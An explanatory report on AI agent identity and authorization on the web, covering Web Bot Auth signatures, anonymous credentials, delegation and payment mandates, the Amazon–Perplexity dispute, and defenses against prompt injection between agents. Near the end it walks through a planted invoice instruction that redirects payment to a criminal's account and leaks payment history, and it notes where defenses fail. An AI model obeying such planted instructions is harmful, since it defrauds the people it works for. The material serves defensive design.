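As with CAPTCHAs, a price stops only attacks that earn less than they cost. A price high enough to stop the most profitable attacks might drive away honest agents. An attacker may also pay with a stolen card or use someone else's key, so the victim gets the bill.

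Ordinary purchases by agents face a more basic obstacle. Osmonbekov quotes Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who says that agents can't take full part in the online economy because nobody has yet solved payments and liability for them.

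## Verified identity: agents that sign their requests

Per-operator limits and prices work only if a site knows which operator sent each request. Bots have long identified themselves with a text label and a published list of network addresses, and neither is reliable.

The user agent label is a line of text in a web request that names the software making it. Anyone can copy it, which is how DataDome got into four in five of the sites it tested under a faked ChatGPT-style name. An honest agent may also have a reason to hide its name. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, may present itself as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly.

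A copied label can also harm the bot it belongs to. A site's robots.txt file, which sets out where bots may go, uses this label to identify them. Nottingham (2026) warns in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that a site may punish an honest bot for an impostor's visits.

Address lists are harder to fake, but they go out of date. Many operators rent servers from a cloud company, which may later give the same address to another customer. A bot that moves to a new address loses its good reputation, and a bot that shares an address with a spammer may end up on a blocklist. Buying a block of addresses is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. An operator could instead agree on a secret password with individual sites, but not with every site on the web.

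### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, adds a digital signature to each request. The signer keeps a private key secret and can give the matching public key to anyone. Only the private key can produce a valid signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message.

In the September 2026 draft by Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, the process has six steps:

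1. The operator makes a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a key directory, a small file that normally sits at a fixed location on the operator's own domain.
2. For each request, the agent chooses which parts to sign. It must include the domain name or full address of the site it is contacting, and the address of its own key directory.
3. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier computed from the public key, and the tag "web-bot-auth". The tag marks what the signature is for, so that nobody can pass off a signature made for some other system. It doesn't describe the agent's purpose.
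4. The agent signs all of this and sends three extra lines with the request: the signature, the list of what it covers, and the directory's address.
5. The site fetches the public key from the directory, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
6. The site applies its own policy, such as admitting the agent, limiting its pace or blocking it.

A site that checks a signature may find it valid or invalid, or may be unable to decide, for example because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to leave undecided requests to their existing bot defenses.

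A site recognizes an agent by the directory's address, not by the key, so the operator can replace its keys regularly without losing its reputation.

The draft requires sites to look up each key by its directory's address as well as its identifier, to stop attackers from passing off their requests as someone else's. Suppose an attacker publishes a key in its own directory and visits a site, which stores the key. The attacker then sends a second request, signed with the same key, that names OpenAI's directory. A site that looks up keys only by identifier would find the stored key, accept the signature and credit the request to OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't prevent this, because the site would never have consulted its directory.

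### What one signature covers

Suppose a shopping agent orders one kettle by submitting a request to a page on the shop's site, with the product and quantity in the body. The draft's minimum signature covers only the shop's domain name, the address of the agent's directory, and details such as the expiry time. A fuller signature could also cover the method (whether the request reads or submits data), the path (which page it goes to), and a digest (a short code computed from the body).

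The table shows whether the signature would still pass the shop's check after someone altered the request.

| Alteration | Minimum signature | Fuller signature |
|---|---|---|
| Send the order to another shop | Fails | Fails |
| Extend the expiry time | Fails | Fails |
| Name another operator's directory | Fails | Fails |
| Send the order to a different page of the same shop | Passes | Fails |
| Change one kettle to fifty | Passes | Fails, if the shop recomputes the digest |
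| Change a search term at the end of the page's address | Passes | Passes |
| Send an exact copy before the expiry time | Passes | Passes |

The agent can prevent changes to the search term by signing the full address. The shop can catch exact copies by asking the agent to include a one-time number and rejecting any number it has seen before, but the draft doesn't require this.

With the minimum signature, anyone who obtains one of the agent's requests can order fifty kettles in its name until the signature expires. Encryption keeps most outsiders from seeing the request, but a careless intermediary could leak it. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and the one in their example lasts about three hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests roughly one minute because it doesn't check for copied requests.

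Engineers disagree about whether these signatures are secure enough. Patton (2025), who works at Cloudflare, and Jonathan Hoyland were concerned that the signatures might be insufficient for this use. Patton raised the concern on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The two proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection.

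According to the minutes of a November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), Brian Campbell preferred mutual TLS, in which the client proves its identity when it opens the connection, and thought it would cost less. But many sites sit behind a network such as Cloudflare's, which receives the request and opens a second connection to the site. Meunier and Major put the signature in the request so that the site can still check it after the request passes through such a network.

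### A card that states purpose and pace

A signature carries almost no information about what an agent does. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that operators also publish a signature agent card, a short file describing the agent. Their example card lists:

- a name, a logo and a contact address;
- the trigger, which is "fetcher" if a user starts each request and "crawler" if the agent scans by itself;
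- the purpose for which the operator collects data, and the kind of content it wants, which in the example is cat pictures;
- the robots.txt rules that the agent follows;
- the expected pace, on average 10 requests a second and at most 100, and the error code that makes the agent slow down.

Nearly all the fields are optional, and the format for the expected pace isn't settled.

The expected pace could help when a new agent has no history from which to set an activity baseline. A site could start from the operator's own figure and treat traffic far above it as a warning. The site should also decide whether the figure is acceptable, since an average of 10 requests a second adds up to 864,000 a day.

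A false statement of purpose is harder to catch, because a site can see which pages an agent fetches but not what the operator does with them. An attacker can publish a card that describes its agent as a harmless price checker. The card is more useful as a commitment by operators that have a reputation to lose.

### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and began accepting its signatures that July. The charter of the IETF's working group, in *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set April 2026 as the date for submitting a finished specification. According to Rijo, the group did not adopt the draft until September 1, 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which may still change.

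The largest companies have moved cautiously. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* states that Google signs only a subset of requests from Google-Agent, and Rijo reports that Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's browser service for companies building agents both sign their requests. Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard to build agent payment systems on Web Bot Auth.

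Meta appears to have started signing some requests in October. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that DataDome has seen signatures on some requests from Muse and from one of Meta's crawlers since about October 12. Meta had not announced the change, and its public crawler documentation still described only a check of network addresses. DataDome gave no exact share but called the number of signed requests relatively small, and said sites would still need to examine visitors' browsers.

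Signatures help only with the agents that use them, so the share of agents that sign matters. In the earlier example where agents sent half of a site's harmless requests, only about 6% of flagged requests were abusive. Suppose the site exempts agents with a signature it trusts, and no attacker has one. If 80% of the harmless agent requests carried such a signature, about 22% of flagged requests would be abusive, but if only 10% did, the figure would stay at about 6%.

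Signing also does little for an agent if sites ignore the signature. In *Cloudflare & Browserbase*, Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for agents, compares a signed identity to a passport and notes that the identity's value depends on how many partners accept it and can check it.

### Signed cards between agents

Web Bot Auth is for websites that mainly serve people. The IETF group's charter excludes APIs and communication between agents, where checking whether a sender seems human is least useful.

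A2A has its own optional signature, which goes on the agent card that each agent publishes to describe itself. The operator puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, then signs it and attaches the signature. Another agent can check the signature before sending a task.

Suppose a travel agent finds a hotel's agent through an online directory, but a thief has altered the directory's copy of the card to redirect bookings. The signature on the altered card will fail verification. But the thief could also write a card for a made-up hotel and sign it with their own key, and that signature would be valid. The travel agent therefore needs a trustworthy way to learn which key belongs to the real hotel.

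The card also identifies only the agent that offers a service. When the travel agent contacts the hotel's agent, the hotel's card doesn't show who is calling, so the hotel's agent has to rely on the login method that the card specifies. The card's signature doesn't cover later messages either, so it can't show that a booking request arrived unaltered or that it is harmless.

### What a valid signature leaves open

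Under the draft, a valid signature shows only that someone with a key from a particular directory signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't reveal who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. People often describe a signature as proof of who operates an agent, which is a stronger claim than the draft makes.

Amazon's service signs all its customers' traffic with its own key. A site that checks the signature learns that the request came through Amazon, but not which company built the agent, so it can't block one misbehaving customer without blocking everyone else who uses the service. Rijo reports that Amazon plans to use a separate key for each customer.

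The same problem arises with a consumer assistant that serves millions of people. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how servers can identify the intermediary but not the user behind it. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that sites can now act against one account behind a shared agent using a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for the account. Identifying the account doesn't establish whether the user asked for a particular action, which is a question of delegated authority.

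Signatures also don't make identities scarce. An attacker can abandon a directory that sites have blocked and set up another. The draft, which is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests", makes no attempt to prevent this. The attacker may not even need to buy a new domain, because one domain can have any number of subdomains, each with its own directory. A site that gives every new signer a generous allowance would therefore have the same problem as one that limits requests by network address when addresses are cheap.

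For those clients, a signature means that an honest agent no longer has to look human to be treated consistently, and an impostor can't use its name. The site can also track each signer's behavior and decide how much to trust that signer, which is impossible with a label that anyone can copy.

Agents that don't sign remain as hard to judge as before. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) notes that some agents act inside the customer's own browser or app and may be indistinguishable from the customer. Attackers have no reason to sign. Treating every unsigned request as suspicious would flag most requests, including those from people. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is automated, human or evading anything.

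Someone who steals a private key can sign any request as its owner until sites stop accepting the key. The draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can only remove it from the directory, and each site will keep accepting it until its stored copy of the directory expires, which can take up to 24 hours in the draft's example. Short expiry times on signatures limit how long a copied request can be used, but they don't stop someone with the stolen key from signing new requests.

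An attacker may not need the agent's signing key. If a prompt injection causes the agent to send a harmful request, the agent will sign it like any other, and the signature will be valid. The site's owner will at least know which operator to contact.

### Who decides which agents get in

Any site can fetch a public key and check a signature itself, but many will leave this to the network in front of them. That gives a few large companies influence over which agents can access the web.

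Cloudflare proposed the protocol, employs one of the draft's two authors, checks signatures for the sites on its network and decides which agents to list as trustworthy. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* sets three conditions for its category of "signed agents": an end user generally directs the agent; the agent's platform signs the requests; and the agent follows Cloudflare's policy, a condition unrelated to cryptography.

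Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures but objects to Cloudflare's program. Operators have to apply, meet the policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes them from the list if their traffic drops off. The article describes this as both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. The traffic requirement could be especially hard for a new agent to meet, because it may need to be on the list before sites will let it send much traffic.

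The working group has known about this risk from the start. Its *DRAFT Charter* stated that the design should not introduce new "choke points" around bot identity. The approved charter is milder and commits the group to "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

One safeguard is competition between lists. Guerreiro and colleagues define a registry as a plain list of links to agents' cards or keys, which anyone can publish and any site can adopt. A group of libraries, for example, could maintain its own list of research crawlers. But an operator would want to be on the most widely used lists, and those may well belong to the largest networks.

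Signing requests could help or hurt small operators. Nottingham argues that signatures would free them from depending on the reputation of rented network addresses, which currently favors companies rich enough to own theirs. But Nottingham also reports a fear that sites will eventually require every bot to authenticate, which would make new bots harder to introduce and could push some markets toward centralization. Both effects seem plausible, and because signing costs little, the outcome will depend mostly on how sites treat unfamiliar signers.

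A reliable name also makes it easier to block a bot whose work is unwelcome. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) gives three examples: government sites could block bots that track law enforcement, employers could block bots that look for discrimination, and shops could block bots that compare prices. Some people in the debate think sites need this power after the surge in AI traffic, while others see bots as a check on powerful sites. Nottingham adds that some bots are powerful too, so a rule that favors bots doesn't necessarily favor the weaker side.

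Privacy is also a problem for people who run their own agents. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person, and suggest that a key represent a company, a role or a product. That works for customers of a large service, because their requests mix with everyone else's. But sites could still track someone who runs an agent at home under a personal domain, since no one else's requests come from that domain.

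Rescorla and Barnes propose a system in which a bot can show that it is trustworthy without giving its name:

1. The bot registers with an anchor, an organization that checks it against a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a payment of $100.
2. The anchor gives the bot a signed endorsement.
3. On its first visit to a site, the bot presents a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one.
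4. The site, or a service working for it, gives the bot a credential that is good for a limited number of requests.

The proof includes a code computed for that site and period. If the bot applied again, the code would be the same, so the bot can't collect a second allowance. The site can therefore limit each bot's requests without identifying the bots.

Because the bots are anonymous, a site can't block or audit an individual one. If a bot misbehaves, the site can wait for its allowance to run out or reject everyone with an endorsement from the same anchor. Network addresses and browser fingerprints may still reveal a bot's identity. The proposal is at an early stage and has had little security analysis.

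It also shifts gatekeeping to the anchor, which decides which bots receive an endorsement. Rescorla and Barnes would like a bot to need only a few endorsements to visit most sites, and the simplest way to do that is to have few anchors. They suggest that a large delivery network could act as one. Such a network could refuse to endorse a bot, but it couldn't tell which endorsed bot was visiting which site. For a bot that monitors powerful organizations, that privacy would be a real improvement over a signature that includes its name.

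## Delegated authority and proof of a person behind the agent

When a customer logs in to a shop and places an order by hand, the shop can assume that an ordinary browser sent the order, that the account's owner was using it, and that the owner wanted the goods. When an agent places the order, the shop has to ask separately which software is acting, for whom, and with what permission.

A signed request helps with the first question. An agent that logs in with its user's password can do everything the user can do on the site, and the shop can't tell whether the user asked for a purchase or only a price comparison. The shop may therefore be wrong to think the login answers the other two questions.

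### Passing on part of one's authority

Delegating authority to an agent gives it less power than sharing a password with it. The principal issues a token, a signed statement of who may use it, for what, and until when, and can revoke it early. An agent that hands part of the job to another agent adds a second token, which may remove permissions but never add any. Each later token in the chain is limited in the same way by the one before it.

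Suppose a traveler asks an AI travel agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon and gives it a token that allows it to spend up to $800 on flights and hotels within the next 24 hours. The travel agent finds a $430 flight and asks a separate payment agent to pay for it. It gives the payment agent a second token, which allows one payment of up to $430, to this airline, for this booking, within ten minutes. The airline receives both tokens with the payment request.

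| Link | What the airline can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler to travel agent | The traveler's key signed the token, which is still valid and names the travel agent's key | Whether the traveler read the terms |
| Travel agent to payment agent | The travel agent's key signed the second token, and its limits fall within the first | Whether this flight suits the traveler |
| Payment agent to airline | The payment agent's key signed the request, which matches the booking and costs no more than $430 | Whether other purchases have used up the $800 |

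A thief who copies the tokens can't use them without the payment agent's private key. An attacker who hijacks the payment agent can pay only this airline, and no more than $430. Hijacking the travel agent is worse, because it puts the whole $800 at risk.

The last cell of the table marks a gap. Suppose the travel agent also gives two hotel-booking helpers a $370 token each. Every token is narrower than the traveler's, so each passes its checks, but together the tokens allow $1,170 of spending. Someone has to keep a running total, and the traveler's card issuer is well placed to do so because it handles every payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Bounded Agents that stores the session's history and budgets so it can reject forbidden combinations of actions.

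Revocation also requires up-to-date information. If the traveler cancels the trip, an airline that checks only signatures and expiry times won't know. It can ask the issuer about every token, which takes time, or accept only tokens that expire quickly. The ten-minute token would keep working for at most ten minutes after the traveler cancels.

Canceling the first token should cancel everything that depends on it, but one agent may serve several principals. If the traveler's employer uses the same payment agent, the traveler's cancellation shouldn't cut off the employer. The survey describes VERA, a system that treats delegations as links in a graph. A shared agent keeps its access after one link is revoked, as long as another independent path of authorization is still valid.

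### From app permissions to agent permissions

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed building such tokens from OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is. People already use this kind of permission when they let a scheduling app read their calendar.

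The credential identifies the agent, describes its properties, links it to the user and lists what it may do. A service can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that the person permitted the action. The link to the person can be as weak as an email account or as strong as a formal digital identity.

A user can already tell an agent to stay within a budget, but the limit holds only if the model follows the instruction. An attacker may persuade the model to ignore it, and the shop never sees the limit. South and colleagues propose that the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit itself.

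The credential can also list what an agent can't do. In one hypothetical example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent reads only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it hadn't used all the available information. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

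Users are unlikely to write access rules themselves, so the proposal includes a way to translate ordinary-language permissions into rules that software can enforce. This translation is probably the hardest part to get right. If a user asks for "a reasonable hotel" and a model sets a limit of $900 a night, cryptography will stop any later agent from raising the limit but won't correct the model's mistake.

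Permission to talk can also be separate from permission to act. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called SAGA that decides whether one agent may contact another and, separately, whether to authorize its later requests. A hotel's agent could therefore answer questions from any traveler's agent but accept bookings only from those with a suitable token.

### Payment mandates

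Companies have worked out delegation in the most detail for payments. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, has two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods. A payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for it. If the user is present, they approve the final basket directly. If not, the process runs as follows:

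1. The shopping agent turns the user's request into constraints, such as a maximum price, and puts them in "open" mandates along with its own public key.
2. A trusted screen shows the constraints to the user and obtains approval.
3. The agent assembles a basket, and the merchant signs the contents and prices.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates, which contain a hash, or digest, of the merchant's basket, so the purchase fails if anyone alters the basket afterward.
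5. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, checks the payment mandate against the user's constraints and releases a credential for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandate and the hash, then takes payment.
7. The merchant and the payment processor each return a signed receipt.

The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. No language model may operate the trusted screen, and deterministic code must do all the checking.

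The agent still drafts the constraints, so a prompt injection could make it ask for a limit of $800 instead of $80, and a hurried user might approve that. The specification also lets a merchant accept an open mandate signed by a trusted agent provider instead of the user, in which case the merchant relies on the provider's word that the user agreed.

An agent could also try to use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one. A hijacked agent might ignore that rule, so the credential provider would be wise to keep its own record of used mandates.

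The Lisbon trip would need more than AP2 currently offers, because the specification defers rules for passing mandates from one shopping agent to another. It also leaves open how to resolve disputes. The mandates and receipts are good evidence of what the user approved and what the merchant sold, but a bank or court would still have to decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing while staying within its limits.

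### A real person, within a quota

A site that offers free pages may only want to stop one person from posing as a thousand, and may not care whom an agent works for. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024, *Personhood credentials*). An issuer, such as a government, checks that each applicant is a person and gives them only one credential.

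To enforce a quota, a site can combine this with an anonymous rate-limited credential. In simplified form, the holder has a secret number *s*, and each request uses a counter *i* between 1 and the quota *N*. The holder's software computes a tag,

*T* = *F*(*s*, site, day, *i*),

where *F* is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The software sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that *s* belongs to a valid credential and that *i* is within the quota. The site stores the tag and refuses any tag it has seen before. If *N* is 100, the 101st request of the day has to reuse a counter, which produces an old tag. The tags otherwise look random, so the site can't tell which requests came from the same person, and two sites can't compare their records.

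This would give all of a person's agents a single budget, even on different machines, as long as they share the credential and coordinate their counters. To send a million requests a day, an attacker would need the credentials of 10,000 people.

Rescorla and Barnes explain why a limit on the issuer as a whole isn't enough. An issuer may have a huge number of subscribers, only a few of whom visit a given site. A limit high enough for all its subscribers would let those few send far too much traffic.

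Anonymous Credit Tokens, another design, work more like a prepaid card. A holder with 100 credits might spend one on a search. The site takes the old token and issues a new one for 99 credits, without learning whose it is. If the request was abusive, the site can withhold the new token. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) says a site can block a malicious user without identifying anyone, and this mechanism helps explain how. The block may last only until the user gets new credits, because the issuer doesn't know who misbehaved.

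Simpler anonymous tokens are already widely used. Cloudflare has used Privacy Pass, an internet standard for such tokens, since 2019 and now handles billions of tokens a day. According to Mozilla's *PACT Anonymous Credentials for the Web* (2026), Apple introduced Private Access Tokens across its devices in 2022. An Apple user receives a limited batch of one-time tokens and can present them to websites without linking the visits. Mozilla reports that the limits on tokens have been effective for sites.

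The more flexible designs are less mature. Anonymous rate-limited credentials and Anonymous Credit Tokens were still drafts in April 2026, though anyone can try the tokens in Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo*. Mozilla made its own proposal, PACT, in June.

Apple's tokens depend on evidence that the request comes from an approved device, so they aren't personhood credentials. Someone with three devices could have three allowances, and an agent running on an approved device might well be able to use its tokens. That may be good enough for limiting traffic, but it isn't for a survey or a vote.

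### Lending, selling and losing credentials

People can lend, sell or steal credentials. If 1% of a million holders rented out credentials that each allowed 100 requests a day, the buyers could send a million requests a day. This resembles the trade in CAPTCHA solutions, but the defender is better off because a worker who can solve puzzles all day has only one credential to sell.

Anonymity makes this trade hard to detect, because a site that can't link two visits can't tell that the same credential was used in Lisbon and then in Jakarta an hour later. An issuer can tie the credential to one device, as researchers have suggested for trusted browser accounts, but the owner could still let someone else's agent use that device.

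The issuer also gains power over who can use the web. Mozilla describes an earlier scheme in which an outside party would have approved devices and operating systems, and each website would have decided which software to accept. If sites had adopted lists of approved browsers, building a new browser would have become almost impossible. Cloudflare, which operates one of the largest systems of this kind, agrees that anonymous credentials on the open web shouldn't depend on a single gatekeeper.

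Adding issuers reduces each one's power but weakens the quota. If five issuers each give a person one credential, and a site accepts them all, that person has five times the intended allowance. The site can avoid this by accepting only one issuer, but that issuer is then a gatekeeper again. Issuers could compare their lists of applicants, but this would considerably reduce privacy.

Any check an issuer uses will exclude some people. A government that requires identity papers will turn away people who have none, and a device check will exclude people whose devices are old or unusual. CAPTCHAs have shown that even a small failure rate matters when people must pass the test to enter a site. A site could give people without credentials a lower allowance instead of blocking them.

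A personhood credential also does not show what its holder intends. A fraudster can get one legitimately and may need only a single request to empty a stolen account, so a quota would not stop the theft.

Personhood credentials and delegation work best together. South and colleagues suggest that online spaces meant for people could admit agents acting for a verified person. For example, a social network that must check its users' ages could let a verified adult's agent read that adult's messages without treating the agent as a person or an intruder.

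### When the user agrees and the site refuses

A delegation token can prove that the user gave an agent permission, but the site may have refused permission. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, is about this conflict. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser communicates directly with Amazon.

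Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. CX Dive reported that Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in a customer's "right to hire labor", meaning the right to hire an assistant or employee to act for them.

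A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court's view was that an agent may break the law by entering an account against the site's wishes, even with the user's permission. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order and then threw it out on August 4.

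The appeals court's decision depended on who was "accessing" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then entered. The court instead concluded that the user accesses the computers, with the assistant as a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals.

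The court didn't rule that a user's permission overrides a site's refusal. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes a footnote stating that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

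Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The central conflict remains unresolved because the appeals court ruled on hacking law, not on whether Amazon can enforce terms that forbid its customers to use an agent.

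The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Signed requests and delegation tokens could settle both complaints, because the agent would identify itself and wouldn't need a password. They wouldn't meet Amazon's main demand, that other companies' shopping agents respect a store's decision not to take part. Amazon compares these agents and stores to food delivery apps and the restaurants they order from.

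Both sides have a reasonable case. A store may have to deal with returns and complaints when an agent buys the wrong thing. But Amazon also has its own shopping agent, and it objects that outside agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages. In the comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman argues that sites need the power to exclude attackers but will claim more of it than they should.

The August ruling may also help Muse less than Comet, because Muse runs in Meta's cloud and its requests reach Amazon from there rather than from the customer's computer. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that make agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other companies' sites. Companies that follow this advice will run more agents inside their customers' browsers, where websites have the most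 trouble telling an agent from a person.

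## Judging a message by its origin and permitted effects

A valid delegation token shows that an agent may act for someone, but an authorized agent can still pass on a harmful message. Suppose a company handles its bills with three agents: an intake agent that reads invoices, a payment agent that pays them, and an orchestrator that divides the work between them. A regular supplier's agent sends a $4,800 invoice for steel brackets. The description line contains a hidden instruction to pay a different bank account and email the company's payment history to an outside address. A criminal planted the instruction in the supplier's product catalog.

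The company can check where an invoice came from, whether it follows the agreed format, and what actions it is allowed to trigger. Checking whether it reads like human writing doesn't help, because an invoice is mostly codes and numbers.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) essentially argues that prompt injection works because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data.

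An ordinary computer can mark part of its memory as data so that the processor won't run it as code. A language model reads the user's request and the invoice as one text and chooses its next action based on all of it. An instruction in the invoice can therefore make the agent use any of its privileges.

Researchers have studied what agents read more than what agents can do. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with inputs, such as prompt injections and jailbreaks, and only four papers (4.7%) dealt with actions, such as the misuse of tools.

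### Signatures and provenance

Agents can sign the messages they send each other and attach a provenance record, which lists the agent that wrote the message, the task it belongs to and everyone who contributed to it. The receiver checks the signature first and sets unsigned messages aside.

Checking signatures would expose an invoice from an impostor, or one that somebody altered on the way. It wouldn't stop the invoice in the example, because the supplier's own agent sent it and signed the hidden instruction along with the rest. Messages from a hijacked intake agent would also carry valid signatures.

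The provenance record is more useful here, as long as the agents fill it in accurately. It could show that the description came from a catalog, and the company could refuse to follow instructions in catalog text. But a label only helps if some part of the system acts on it. *Prompt Infection* (2024), an early study of injections that copy themselves from agent to agent, found that tagging messages wasn't enough on its own.

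Signing messages should not prevent any tasks from being completed if every agent does it, but tasks can stall when some partners don't sign. For example, a company that sets aside all unsigned messages would stop paying some honest suppliers until a person stepped in.

### Checking against a fixed format

The company could accept only invoices with an agreed set of fields, such as an order number, an amount, a due date, an account number and a description. A short program that doesn't use a language model can reject any message with an extra field or a value of the wrong type.

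The invoice in the example would pass because the hidden instruction is in the description, where any text is valid. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes the same weakness in meeting requests, where a sender can put manipulative text in the field meant for the meeting's context. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes letting the agent that reads untrusted text pass only restricted types, such as whole numbers and yes-or-no values, to the agent that acts. The payment agent would then see the amount but not the description, which is free text.

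Many outside agents write prose instead of filling in fields. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, convert such messages in three stages:

1. A language model turns the message into fields from a fixed list for that kind of task.
2. An ordinary program checks every field and removes anything the list doesn't allow.
3. The program replaces names and other free text with placeholders, such as "hotel_1", and restores the originals when the assistant replies.

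A second firewall limits what the assistant can reveal, for example by reducing a home address to a general area. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested both firewalls together on 864 attacks in conversations about travel, real estate and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the success rate fell from 60% to 3% for attempts to manipulate its actions and from 84% to 10% for attempts to extract private information. The quality of the completed tasks stayed the same or improved.

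A format check can't verify that a correctly formatted value is true. In the example, it would remove the order to email the payment history, since no field exists for that. But the criminal's account number would pass if it appeared in the account field. The converting model could also enter $48,000 instead of $4,800, either by mistake or because it followed the hidden instruction.

The approach also depends on knowing in advance what the agents will discuss. Abdelnabi and colleagues have a language model derive the fields from harmless past conversations. If a supplier offers to deliver half the order early in return for a deposit, and no field covers that, the offer doesn't get through.

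### Only the permissions a role needs

Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the tools its job requires. The intake agent can read invoices and purchase orders but can't send money or email. The payment agent can pay approved suppliers but can't open the payment history. The operator sets these limits and they apply to every task, unlike a delegation token, which carries a principal's permission.

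The limits have to be enforced outside the model, for instance in a gateway that handles every tool call, because an injection can override a limit written in the prompt. With a gateway, the intake agent cannot send the email even if it tries to follow the instruction.

Least privilege does not prevent an agent from doing harm with the permissions its role requires. The intake agent's job includes telling the payment agent what to pay, so a hijacked intake agent can report the wrong account. The company can reduce this risk by letting the payment agent pay only accounts already on file, but then a supplier that has changed banks must wait for a person to update the record.

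The number of tasks that fail because of restricted permissions depends on how well the operator has predicted what each role needs. For example, an intake agent that can't open email will fail to process an invoice if its missing page arrived in a separate email.

### Tracking untrusted data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, lets an agent use untrusted data without letting that data choose the agent's actions. It builds on a design by the programmer Simon Willison that splits the agent between two language models. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the process has four parts:

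1. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program for the task: read the invoice, extract the details, look up the order and pay.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and extracts the details.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Anything computed from the invoice inherits the invoice's label.
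4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policies.

The hidden instruction can't make this agent email the payment history, because the program has no such step and the model that wrote it never received the instruction. But if the program takes the bank account number from the invoice, the criminal can redirect the payment without adding a step. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an injection can't add an email to a fixed plan but can change the planned email's text.

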